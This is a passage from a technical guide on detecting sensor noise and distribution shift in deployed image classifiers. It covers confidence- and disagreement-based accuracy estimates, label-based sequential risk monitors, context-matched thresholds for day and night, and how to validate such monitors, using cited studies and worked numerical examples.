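Jang and colleagues' results show the same trade-off. When every image was noisy at severity 2, lengthening the window from 10 to 20 steps increased the number of images needed from 180 to 210. When the fault began with only 40% of images noisy, the same change reduced the number from 610 to 450. But the longer window kept raising alarms for a while after the noise had disappeared. An engineer who expects both sudden and intermittent faults can run a short and a long window together, allotting each half of the acceptable false-alarm rate.

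## Estimating whether the noise harms accuracy

An alarm shows that the images have changed. The decision to replace the sensor or retrain the model should depend on how much accuracy the model has lost, and the size of the change predicts that loss poorly.

### Why the same noise can harm one model and not another

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) took a small network trained on clean digits and tested it on blurred, shifted and scribbled-over copies. They counted a change as harmful if it raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. They also tested three strengths of fog on CIFAR-10 photographs, and only the strongest was consistently harmful.

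The damage also depends on the network and its task. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) tested three networks on objects cropped from street scenes. ConvNeXt-Tiny withstood the shifts better than ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. Heavy rain harmed classification more than bounding-box placement, while heavy fog harmed box placement more.

A simple classifier shows how training can change the effect of noise on accuracy. Suppose it multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses the class by the sign of the total. Two versions both give clean images a total of +1 or −1, so they are equally accurate. Independent noise adds a random error to the total with standard deviation σ × ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the summed squared weights. If ‖w‖ is 5 in the first version and 20 in the second, then with noise of σ = 0.08 (20 grey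 levels) the first misclassifies 0.6% of images and the second 27%. Training on noisy images favours the first version, because noise increases the average squared error by σ²‖w‖². A monitor that uses only the images would give the same result for both.

Noise can also reduce accuracy on only some of the objects in a picture. Suppose an object differs from its background by 0.05 in brightness and the noise has σ = 0.2 (51 grey levels). The formula used earlier for the digits 3 and 8 gives the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve in deciding whether the object is present. This minimum is 11% for an object of 10 × 10 pixels but below one in a million for one of 40 × 40 pixels, because the noise averages out over more pixels. Dark objects are also at risk, since they often contrast little with their surroundings and the shadows of a finished picture are often its noisiest part.

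An overall score can hide such a loss. If distant pedestrians make up 5% of all objects and the detector now finds 40% of them instead of 80%, the share of all objects found drops by only 2 percentage points. An engineer should therefore measure the effect of noise separately for small, dark and safety-critical objects.

### Reading a threshold from a performance curve

Before deployment, an engineer can add known amounts of noise to labelled test images and measure the model's accuracy at each level. The engineer then finds the highest noise level at which accuracy is still acceptable and uses the monitored statistic's value at that level as the alarm threshold.

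Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, tested how changes in brightness, rather than noise, affect a network that steers a simulated car. They shifted every pixel by the same number of grey levels, from −120 to +120. The network's steering still followed the correct angles at +40, was borderline at +80 and failed clearly at +120. They place the limit of safe operation between +40 and +80, and at roughly the same distance for darker images.

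They related this limit to the histogram intersection, which is the share of two histograms that overlaps. The table gives the intersection for two pairs of different frames, with one frame of each pair shifted.

| Brightness shift (grey levels) | −80 | −40 | 0 | +40 | +80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Second pair | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

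With an alarm threshold between 0.28 and 0.37, both pairs would pass at ±40 and fail at ±80. The range is narrow because the statistic also depends on the scene. At +40, it is 0.63 for one pair and 0.37 for the other, so if a few more pairs were tested, there might be no threshold that works for all of them. Sikar and Garcez also judged the safe limit from a plot of steering angles, but a manufacturer would need to state the tolerated error as a number.

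The same procedure works for noise. In the factory camera example, suppose the model classifies 97.0% of parts correctly, and added noise of 4, 6 and 8 grey levels lowers this to 96.1%, 94.6% and 92.0%. If the factory tolerates a loss of 2 points, linear interpolation puts the limit at about 5.5 grey levels of added noise. At that limit, the noise estimate would rise from its normal 1.50 to √(1.50² + 5.5²) = 5.7. The earlier threshold of 1.74 would raise an alarm at a much lower noise level, so the factory can have someone check the fan at 1.74 and stop the belt at 5.7.

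Testing the same images with and without noise makes the curve more precise. Suppose that among 2,000 images, noise turns 60 correct answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy then drops by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.45 points. If the clean and noisy tests used different images, the standard error would be about 0.9 points.

The curve is valid only for the model and the kind of noise used to produce it. Retraining the model or using a new denoiser in the camera can change it. Where possible, the engineer should add the noise to raw images and then run the complete processing chain, because noise added to already processed images lacks the blotches that real processing leaves.

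### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A performance curve covers only simulated faults, so several methods instead estimate accuracy from the model's outputs on unlabeled live images.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses labelled images from normal operation to set a confidence threshold. The engineer chooses the threshold so that the share of these images below it equals the model's error rate on them. If the model is wrong on 10% of the images and 10% have a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 25% of live images later fall below 0.62, the method estimates the accuracy at 75%.

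The method assumes that, after the shift, the share of images below the threshold still equals the share the model gets wrong. These need not be the same images, as long as each error above the threshold is offset by a correct answer below it. Noise can upset this balance. If the model is wrong on 30% of noisy images, but half of these errors and all correct answers are above the threshold, the estimated error rate is 15%. In the worst case, heavy noise makes the network assign nearly every image to one class with 99% confidence, and the estimated accuracy is then close to 100%.

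Networks do become overconfident in this way. Diet and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark in which models became more confident as artificial shifts grew stronger. They also report that adjusting confidence to match accuracy on normal images stops working under even a mild shift.

No method that uses only the images and the model's outputs can avoid this problem in general. Suppose a model classifies a group of noisy images as 8s with 99% confidence. Its accuracy on them is 100% if they are 8s and 0% if they are 3s. Without a correct label for any such image, the estimated accuracy is the same in both cases. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) therefore concludes that estimates from confidence or disagreement can work well in practice but offer no guarantee.

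### Disagreement between models and D3M

Another way to estimate errors is to train two networks on the same data from different random starting weights and count how often their answers differ. With ten classes and independent errors, two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images disagree on about 19%. A rise in disagreement suggests a rise in errors.

This estimate assumes that the networks make different mistakes. But if neither network was trained on noisy images, noise may cause both to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is now wrong on 40% of images, four times as many as before, and both give the same wrong answer on 30%. If their other errors fall on different images, they disagree on 20%, almost the same as before, so the monitor has almost no change to detect.

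D3M, or Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, generates the alternative models without training several networks. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. It has three steps:

1. The engineer trains a network whose last layer produces a bell curve for each class score instead of a single number. Random draws from these curves act as slightly different models.
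2. On normal images, the monitor takes a random group of, say, 50 images and counts how often each draw's answers differ from the network's average prediction. It stores the highest disagreement rate among the draws, then repeats this for many groups.
3. In operation, it computes the same maximum for 50 live images and raises an alarm if the result exceeds, for example, 90% of the stored values.

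The deployed device does not need the training images, and the monitor never retrains the network. Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other methods, including Detectron, which trains new networks to disagree with the deployed one, and black-box shift detection, which compares the classifier's outputs. They used two image datasets on which classifiers are known to lose accuracy: CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set in the style of CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently. The table shows detection rates at an intended false-alarm rate of 10%.

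| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Black-box shift detection | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |

D3M also had a low false-alarm rate on hospital records from successive half-years, where the model's performance barely changed. None of these tests involved sensor noise. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M's detection rates vary more between runs than those of other methods and that it needs careful tuning.

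Their theory covers two-class problems in which the correct label for a given image does not change. It shows that increased disagreement implies a loss of accuracy if the increase is at least

2(κ + ε)

where ε is the model's error rate on normal data and κ is a limit on the total variation distance between normal and live images. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Sensor noise makes it large, because "the estimated noise level is above a threshold" is such an event. The failed fan in the factory example produced a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.38 in the noise estimates, so κ is at least 0.38 and disagreement would have to rise by at least 76 percentage points. For noise that an estimator can reliably recognise in a single image, κ is close to 1 and the condition is impossible to meet. D3M may still work in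 such cases, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the proof does not rule out alarms over benign noise.

D3M can also miss confident errors. The random draws vary only the last layer, so they all use the same features. If noise moves these features well into the region of a wrong class, nearly every draw predicts that class and disagreement stays low.

### Monitoring the error rate with labels

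With some correct labels from the field, an engineer can test the error rate directly. The labelled check in *Failing Loudly* does this once, after an alarm. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas continuously tests the risk, which is the average loss, for any loss with fixed upper and lower limits. The risk is the error rate if each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right one as 0.

The monitor needs two bounds. U is an upper bound on the original risk, calculated from labelled images before deployment. L_t is a lower bound on the running risk, the average since monitoring began, after t labelled images from the field. The monitor raises an alarm when

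L_t > U + tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas choose the lower bound so that it probably holds at every time t at once, using mathematics closely related to the betting methods of the previous section. A false alarm is one raised when the running risk has never exceeded the original risk plus the tolerance. If the probability that U fails is at most δ_S, and the probability that at least one lower bound fails is at most δ_T, then the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. A benign shift therefore seldom triggers an alarm, however visible it is.

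Uncertainty about the original risk makes the monitor less sensitive. Suppose a model is wrong on 8% of 1,000 labelled images, and the engineer sets δ_S at 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/0.05)/2,000) = 3.9 points, so U is 11.9%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm limit is 16.9%. If noise raises the error rate to 15%, the increase exceeds the tolerance, but the monitor will probably never raise an alarm, because its lower bound is designed to stay below the true rate. With 10,000 labelled images, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points and the limit to 14.2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds that use the variance of the losses, which gave a margin of about 2.5 points with 1,000 images in their simulations.

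The number of labels needed in the field can be large. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, derive an approximate delay for a fault that is present from the start:

number of labels = ln(1/δ_T) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)v), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

Δ is the true error rate minus the alarm limit, v is the variance of a single loss, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With the alarm limit at 16.9%, δ_T = 5% and the best choice of λ, the monitor needs about 220 labels to detect an error rate of 25% and about 1,100 to detect one of 20%. If a technician labels ten images a day, detection takes about three weeks in the first case and nearly four months in the second.

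### Adding synthetic labels

Zhang and colleagues reduce this delay by also using unlabelled images. A second model, such as a larger network, produces synthetic labels for them. These contain errors, so the monitor uses a small number of true labels to correct the result. At each time step, the estimated risk is

R̂ = η × A + B − η × C

- A is the deployed model's average loss on the unlabelled images, measured against the synthetic labels.
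- B is its average loss on the labelled images, measured against the true labels.
- C is its average loss on the same labelled images, measured against the synthetic labels.

The factor η determines how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels. Suppose η is 1 and the deployed model's predictions differ from the synthetic labels on 18% of 1,500 unlabelled images. On 100 labelled images, they differ from the synthetic labels on 17% and from the true labels on 22%. The estimated error rate is then 18% + 22% − 17% = 23%.

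If both groups of images come from the same distribution, A and C have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and leave the true risk, even if the synthetic labels are poor. This also corrects for confident errors. If noise misleads both models in the same way, A and C are both too low, but B includes the errors.

Good synthetic labels reduce the estimate's variance. Suppose the error rate is 20%, each step has 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and the loss against synthetic labels has the same variance as the true loss. With true labels alone, the estimate for one step has a variance of 0.160. If the two losses have a correlation of 0.5, setting η to 1 raises the variance to 0.171, while the best value, η = 0.47, lowers the variance to 0.123. Zhang and colleagues calculate η from the previous 60 steps, which keeps the estimate correct on average because η does not depend on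 the current images.

A larger η also loosens the lower bound, because single estimates can lie anywhere from −η to 1 + η instead of 0 to 1. The synthetic labels speed up detection only if they reduce the variance enough to compensate.

The alarm rule and its guarantee are the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's, and the guarantee holds however poor the synthetic labels are. The true labels must still be correct and belong to a random sample of the live images. If a technician skips images that are too noisy to read, the labelled images are cleaner than the rest and the correction is too small.

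Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. The deployed model was a ResNet-32 trained on clean images, and a much deeper ResNet trained on the same data supplied the synthetic labels. They gradually increased Gaussian noise from severity 0 to severity 2, which is σ = 0.06 (15 grey levels) in the usual code for small images. Each step had 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images. The true risk exceeded the limit at step 600.

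| Monitor | Labels used | Approximate alarm time | Delay after step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered | True and synthetic | Step 760 | 160 steps |
| Supervised (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | True only | Step 800 | 200 steps |
| Unsupervised | None | No alarm | – |

The synthetic labels shortened the delay by a fifth, a modest gain for 15 extra images per step, although those images needed no manual labeling. The guarantee was also loose, because δ_S + δ_T was 25%, and a stricter limit on false alarms would lengthen the delays. The unsupervised method completely missed a harmful rise in noise, which is the most important result for a camera monitor.

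In a second version of the test, the deployed model generated the synthetic labels itself. Its predictions always match these labels, so with a loss that only counts errors, A and C are always zero and the labels cannot help. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a squared loss, which is higher when the model is less confident. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

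### How a long normal period delays the alarm

All the monitors in this experiment test the average risk since monitoring began. After a long normal period, new errors have to outweigh all the old correct answers. Suppose a camera works normally for a time T, and then a fault raises the error rate by a fixed amount. The average exceeds the tolerance only after

T × tolerance / (rise − tolerance)

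The table gives this delay for a tolerance of 5 percentage points. It ignores statistical uncertainty, so the real delays are longer.

| Normal operation before the fault | Error rate rises by 10 points | By 20 points | By 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 30 days | 30 days | 10 days | 3.3 days |
| 1 year | 1 year | 4 months | 6 weeks |

A fault that makes the model wrong on half of its images could thus go unreported for six weeks, even if every image had a correct label. This would not violate the guarantee, which limits false alarms but not detection delays.

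The CIFAR-10-C experiment probably contains a mild form of this effect. If the error rate rises at a constant rate from the first step, the running average rises half as much as the current error rate. So if it was the running average that crossed the limit at step 600, the current error rate would have crossed it at about step 300.

Restarting the monitor every week solves most of the problem. The old images then delay the alarm by at most 1.75 days for a rise of 20 points. But the limit on the false-alarm probability applies to each week separately, and the monitor has to collect enough labels within the week to raise an alarm.

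Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another solution: start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. A test that starts just after the fault uses no images from before it. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ observations, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test. Setting δ = 0.0001 therefore guarantees an average of at least 10,000 labelled images before a false alarm, but the method no longer bounds the probability of a false alarm over the whole deployment. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) also replaces the running average with change detection, and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the fault raises the loss more.

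### Sequential monitoring without labels

Amoukou and colleagues adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's method to unlabelled camera images. They train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each image. These predictions need not be accurate, because the monitor uses them only to flag images whose predicted error exceeds a threshold. The engineer uses labelled normal images to set the threshold so that it catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags to, say, 20% of flagged images at most.

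The monitor takes the share of live images it flags and subtracts the share of all normal images it flagged by mistake. For example, if it mistakenly flagged 1.6% of all normal images and now flags 20% of live images, at least 18.4% of the live images should have large errors. The monitor lowers this figure to allow for random variation, then compares it with the share of normal images that had large errors.

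The calculation assumes that the share of false flags does not rise after the shift. Noise could easily break this assumption. If the error estimator reacts to grain that the deployed model tolerates, all the extra flags may be false, and the monitor will raise an alarm over benign noise. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their tests, though they don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly.

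The image test used CelebA, a portrait dataset, with a classifier that does poorly on blond men. When the share of blond men rose, the monitor reacted almost as quickly as a version with access to the true errors. However, the error estimator's training data included blond men, whereas a monitor trained on images from a properly working camera would have no noisy examples to learn from. Adding artificial noise to some of the training images would help, at least for the kinds of noise the engineer thinks of.

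On US census data, where the shifts came from differences between states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The original method detected 1% of harmful shifts when the predicted errors were fed directly into it.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed the unsupervised monitor that raised no alarm in the CIFAR-10-C experiment. They designed it for models that keep adjusting themselves to new data. It flags images by a substitute for the loss, such as the model's uncertainty, and uses the bound

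running risk ≥ τ × (share of live images flagged − share of false flags in normal operation)

where τ is the loss above which an error counts as large. Schirmer and colleagues allow the share of false flags to rise, provided that the rise is no greater than the share of large errors the monitor fails to flag. This is a weaker assumption than that of Amoukou and colleagues, because missed errors can offset false flags. However, the bound counts each large error only as τ, even if its loss is 1. With τ = 0.5, the figures from the previous example give a running risk of at least 9.2%, although 18.4% of images have large errors. This caution may partly explain the missing alarm.

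In both methods, confident errors reduce the number of flags without breaking the assumption that limits false alarms. If noise makes the model confidently wrong and the monitor flags no more images than before, the monitor raises no alarm. Its guarantee still holds because it doesn't cover missed degradation. Even a few true labels can reveal such errors. When labels arrive only occasionally, Zhang and colleagues use their own estimate for the steps with labels and Schirmer and colleagues' bound for the steps without. In their tests, this combination still raised alarms earlier than true labels alone, but for the steps without labels it depends on the same assumption about false flags.

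## Operating conditions that cause false alarms and missed degradations

A monitor with a suitable statistic and a correctly calculated threshold can still fail when the reference set doesn't match the camera's varying normal conditions. This commonly happens at nightfall, when gain and noise rise.

### One threshold for day and night

Suppose a road camera has an average noise level of 2 grey levels by day, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between images, and 6 at night, with a standard deviation of 1. An engineer sets a single threshold of 8, which only 2.3% of normal night images exceed. A fault then increases the daytime noise to 5 grey levels. This is 7.5 standard deviations above the daytime mean but still below the threshold, so the monitor raises no alarm.

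A threshold set three standard deviations above the mean of daytime images alone is 3.2, which catches the fault but also flags nearly every normal night image. The engineer can avoid both the missed fault and the false alarms by using a threshold of 3.2 by day and 9 at night.

The table shows the share of images each choice would flag if the estimates are normally distributed. The fault adds noise of √(5² − 2²) = 4.6 grey levels. If the same amount of noise reaches the finished image at night, the average nighttime estimate rises from 6 to 7.5.

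| Threshold | Normal, day | Normal, night | Faulty, day | Faulty, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at all times | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 33% |
| 3.2 at all times | 0.1% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.2 by day, 9 at night | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 7% |

Even with matched thresholds, the fault is hard to see in a single night image. Averaging 16 independent night images would lower the night threshold to 6.75 and make detection almost certain.

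Two-sample tests have the same problem. If half of the reference images come from the day and half from the night, a window of normal images taken only during the day or only at night differs from the reference set by a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of about 0.5. About eight images are enough to detect a difference that large, so the monitor would raise alarms both day and night. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) notes that people often respond to such alarms by making the detector less sensitive, which also makes it worse at finding the changes that matter.

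DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking image data, recommends a mixture of several bell curves when reference images fall into groups such as day and night. In the example, a mixture would accept both normal conditions, but it would also accept the daytime fault, because 5 grey levels is only one standard deviation below the night-time mean. The monitor therefore needs information about which condition each image came from.

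### Matching the reference set to the conditions

The simplest solution is to sort the reference images into groups by gain, exposure or time of day and compare each live image only with its own group. The engineer can then express every estimate as

z = (estimate − group mean) / group standard deviation

A normal image has a z near 0 by day and by night, so one cumulative-sum chart can run through dusk without a jump.

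*WildFit* (2024), a system for wildlife cameras, checks whether the background has changed by comparing a new background picture with the stored one closest in date, using the time of capture to break ties.

Groups become small when the engineer matches several conditions at once. Eight gain settings, six exposure times and four parts of the day make 192 groups, so 10,000 reference images leave an average of 52 per group and far fewer for rare settings. Cobb and Van Looveren avoid fixed groups by giving more weight to images taken under similar conditions. The engineer records a context for each image, such as its gain, and the test then has four steps:

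1. It sets aside the contexts of some live images, for example a quarter of them.
2. For each of these contexts, it computes a maximum mean discrepancy in which only images with similar contexts carry much weight.
3. It averages the results.
4. It relabels all images at random as live or reference, recomputes the average and repeats this many times to obtain a p-value.

When relabelling the images, this test uses a classifier to estimate from the context alone how likely each image is to be live, then assigns the live label with that probability. An ordinary test gives every image the same chance of being labelled live. If the window was recorded at night, night images receive the live label more often, so the difference between day and night no longer counts as evidence of a shift.

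In simulations by Cobb and Van Looveren, ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms when the live contexts covered even a slightly narrower range than the reference contexts. The weighted test kept to its intended false-alarm rate. A simpler method, which selects reference images whose contexts match the live ones and then runs an ordinary test, also did well, but it detected real changes less often. This was especially so when the live contexts formed two separate groups, because it still compares images from one group with images from the other, and the large differences between the groups hide small changes within each.

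They also tested the method on ImageNet photographs in six broad categories, using a classifier's predictions as the context. The simpler method no longer kept to its intended false-alarm rate, because it had to estimate how often each combination of six numbers occurs. The weighted test still kept to that rate, and when only one or two categories had changed, it detected the change more often than an ordinary test. The experiment changed the kinds of objects in the pictures but left the noise unchanged.

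The reference set must include every context that occurs in deployment. If the camera reaches a higher gain on a moonless winter night than it ever used in the reference period, neither method has suitable images for comparison. A monitor should report this as a gap in the reference set instead of raising a noise alarm.

### When the gain itself is a symptom

Matching reference images by gain can hide a fault that raises the gain. Suppose dirt on the lens blocks three quarters of the light. The camera quadruples its gain to keep the picture bright, and where photon noise dominates, the noise doubles from 2 to 4 grey levels. Reference images at that gain also have noise of about 4, so the monitor raises no alarm. Matching by time of day instead would show that the noise is five standard deviations too high.

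Cobb and Van Looveren's method is designed to ignore any change in the images that a change in context can explain. This is right when the context causes the change, as darkness does. But a camera adjusts its gain in response to the image, so a fault can change the image first and the gain afterwards. If gain is treated as context, the method can miss the fault.

The engineer can recover the lost information with a second test. For images taken at a given hour, the joint distribution of gain and noise splits into two factors:

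p(gain, noise | hour) = p(gain | hour) × p(noise | gain, hour)

A change in the distribution of image noise must come from a change in the camera's gain, in the noise at a given gain, or both. A hot sensor mainly increases the noise at a given gain. A dirty lens blocks light, so the camera uses a higher gain than is normal for noon. Storms and tunnels also raise the gain at noon, so a separate light meter or a second camera with the same view is a better guide to the expected gain than the time of day.

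The two tests also help in choosing a response. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish failed sensors from changes in external conditions such as weather and lighting, and mention backup sensors as a remedy for failed sensors. A backup camera with a clean lens would solve the problem in this example, but after sunset it would be just as noisy as the main camera.

### New scenes, cameras and software

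When a camera moves from a motorway to a forest road, its images contain more fine texture, which raises most noise estimates. Almost any test on a representation will also detect the new scene. Such an alarm is false only if the model still works there. In Almansour and Tonguz's experiments, moving to a second collection of aerial photographs lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 97% to 88%, but that of the larger ViT-B/16 only from 98% to 93%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the new scenes would be harmful for ResNet-18 but benign for ViT-B/16.

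Large windows make false alarms over trivial differences more likely. DataEval's test of reconstruction error therefore treats each window as having at most 75 images, however many it contains, so the average error has to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm. This limit also prevents the test from detecting a smaller but persistent rise in noise.

Replacing a camera can cause both false alarms and missed degradations. If the new camera is noisier, the old threshold produces false alarms. If its normal noise is 1 grey level instead of 2, the old daytime threshold of 3.2 would miss a fault that more than doubles the noise to 2.5. A firmware update that changes the denoiser has similar effects. The engineer should record the camera model and firmware version with each image, and collect a new reference set when either changes.

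In field data from mammography (breast X-rays), a cancer detector's scores differed between types of machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran the commercial software on 22,673 examinations from three types of machine. It scores each examination from 0 to 100, and the median score was 10 for Siemens machines, 8 for GE and 3 for Philips. The table compares one threshold for all machines with a separate threshold for each type.

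| Machine | Flagged, common threshold | Cancers flagged, common threshold | Flagged, separate thresholds | Cancers flagged, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 60 of 62 | 12.9% | 58 of 62 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 21 of 33 | 8.4% | 25 of 33 |
| GE | 22.7% | 18 of 20 | 17.2% | 18 of 20 |
| All | 18.6% | 99 of 115 | 12.7% | 101 of 115 |

The cancers in the table are those that radiologists found at screening. Separate thresholds reduced the number of flagged examinations by almost a third, but the software still missed eight of the 33 cancers on the Philips machines. Matching thresholds to devices corrects a shift in the score scale but cannot restore lost accuracy. Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same examinations they used to evaluate them, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. They compared scores but did not compare image noise, which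 is only one of several possible causes of the difference.

Even a large test on past images may not reveal a distribution shift that appears in deployment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it influence care. The trial run revealed a distribution shift, and the system's threshold needed recalibration.

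Changes in how people use a machine can also look like a fault. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), less than 20% of X-ray images were initially antero-posterior views, with the rays passing through the patient from front to back. The share began rising around June 2020 and soon exceeded 40%. The stored view position explained the change, and a monitor could use it to compare each image only with earlier images of the same view.

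These cases concern machines, sites and types of image. None of them shows a monitor detecting a measured rise in sensor noise in the field, and such evidence is scarce. For vehicles, researchers often use simulations instead. *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System* (2024) used the driving simulator CARLA to generate 2,192 sets of images with changes in lighting, weather, season or camera. A simulator can change one condition at a time, which is rarely possible on a road, but its images are only as realistic as its model of the camera.

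### Why a degradation can go unnoticed

A camera's denoiser can keep the measured noise constant while removing details the model relies on. Suppose the sensor noise rises from 2 to 10 grey levels, and the camera responds by averaging every pixel with its neighbours in a 5 × 5 square. If the noise is independent between pixels, the averaging divides it by five, back to 2. It also divides the contrast of a line one pixel wide by five, so a distant cable that stood out by 30 grey levels now stands out by 6. Because the averaging leaves the remaining noise blotchy, a noise estimator may even give a lower reading than it did before the noise rose. The engineer can detect the change by checking the raw data, or by setting an alarm for too little fine detail as well as too much.

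**Pooled cameras.** Averaging noise across a fleet can hide one faulty camera. Suppose 200 cameras like the one in the first example each contribute five daytime images to a window of 1,000, and one camera's noise rises from 2 to 5 grey levels. The fleet average rises by 3/200 = 0.015, while its standard error is 0.4/√1,000 = 0.013. With a threshold of three standard errors, the chance of an alarm is about 3.5%. If the faulty camera's five images are tested separately, their average is 17 standard errors above normal.

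Testing 200 cameras separately also produces more false alarms, about one every four windows with a threshold of three standard errors. Raising the threshold to four standard errors reduces this to about one every 160 windows, and this fault is still easy to detect. Fleet data remain useful for comparing cameras. If all cameras on the same street become noisier at dusk, the cause is probably the light, whereas a rise in only one suggests a fault. But this comparison cannot detect a faulty firmware update that reaches every camera on the same night.

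**Noise in part of the image.** A damaged readout circuit may affect only a few columns of pixels. If it raises the noise from 2 to 10 grey levels in a tenth of the picture, the median-based wavelet estimate for the whole picture rises only to 2.2, or half a daytime standard deviation. The noisy strip, like edges, affects too few wavelet coefficients to move the median much. Dividing the picture into a grid and testing each cell against its own reference solves this problem and shows whether the strip covers the road or the sky.

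**Rolling reference sets.** A fixed reference set contains images from one period, such as the week after installation. A rolling one always contains the most recent images, for example those of the past 30 days, and can therefore absorb slow ageing. If noise grows by r grey levels a day, the difference between today's noise and the average of the previous L days is

r × (L + 1)/2

With r = 0.01 and L = 30, the difference stays at about 0.16 grey levels for as long as the drift continues. If daily averages have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the threshold is five standard deviations, or 0.5, daily variation rarely pushes the difference over the threshold. After a year, the noise has risen by 3.65 grey levels and the monitor has probably raised no alarm. A fixed reference set with the same threshold would have led to an alarm within about seven weeks. A rolling set can also hide a sudden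 fault, because if nobody acts on the alarm, faulty images fill the set within 30 days and the alarm stops. If applied to sensor noise, *WildFit*'s choice of the closest date would also make slow drift hard to detect, because two pictures taken a few days apart show almost the same amount of ageing.

Fixed sets, by contrast, can become unrepresentative as conditions change. DataEval's guide requires a reference set to be both stable and representative, but one recorded in June does not represent snowy scenes. An engineer can keep a fixed set for measurements that depend little on the scene, such as the noise in shielded pixels at a given temperature, and a rolling set for the rest. As another safeguard, the engineer can compare the rolling set with the original one every month. Plotting the size of the difference over time can also reveal slow drift. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical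 Imaging AI* recommends this over plotting p-values, which it finds volatile.

### Validating a monitor before use

Validation should show how much noise the monitor detects, how quickly it responds, how often it raises false alarms, and how much accuracy the model loses at each noise level. It requires recordings from normal operation, some of them raw and labelled.

As with a performance curve, the engineer adds the noise to raw images, before the camera's usual processing. If a raw pixel with signal x has variance ax + b, and the noisier sensor would have a′x + b′, the added noise needs the variance

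(a′ − a)x + (b′ − b)

If heat raises the variance term b from 1 to 4, for example, the engineer adds noise with a standard deviation of √3 ≈ 1.7 raw grey levels to every pixel. This formula doesn't produce stripes or hot pixels. To include them, the engineer can add dark frames from a heated camera of the same type, although this counts the read noise twice.

The engineer then repeats the test at several noise levels. The results below, again invented, are for the road camera by day, with a threshold of 3.2 for each independent image.

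| Added noise in the finished image (grey levels) | Average estimate | Power per image | Average delay (images) | Accuracy loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.8% | 125 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 18% | 6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 99.9% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 8.2 | 100% | 1 | 5.0 |

If the tolerance is 2 percentage points, noise becomes harmful between 4 and 8 grey levels. The low power at 1 and 2 grey levels therefore doesn't matter for accuracy, although it may matter to someone who wants early warning of a failing fan. The threshold is also lower than necessary. At 4.0, the monitor would still detect all harmful noise, and the expected false alarm rate would fall from about one in 740 normal images to one in several million.

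In *Distributional Drift Detection in Medical Imaging with Sketching and Fine-Tuned Transformer* (2024), 1% random noise lowered a similarity score from nearly 100% to about 81%. This high sensitivity to weak noise is an advantage only if such noise harms the model or signals a developing fault.

When replaying normal recordings to count false alarms, the engineer should count them separately for each condition, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate in one condition. If a monitor raises ten false alarms in 1,000 hours and all ten occur during 20 hours of rain at night, it raises one every two hours in the conditions where people need to trust it.

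Validation can include changes in use as well as noise. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that Merkow and colleagues simulated two problems in a stream of X-rays. They added images on which the classifier had low confidence to imitate falling performance. They also added side views and images of children, which the model was not meant to handle, to imitate errors in the clinic's workflow.

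### A test on landing aircraft

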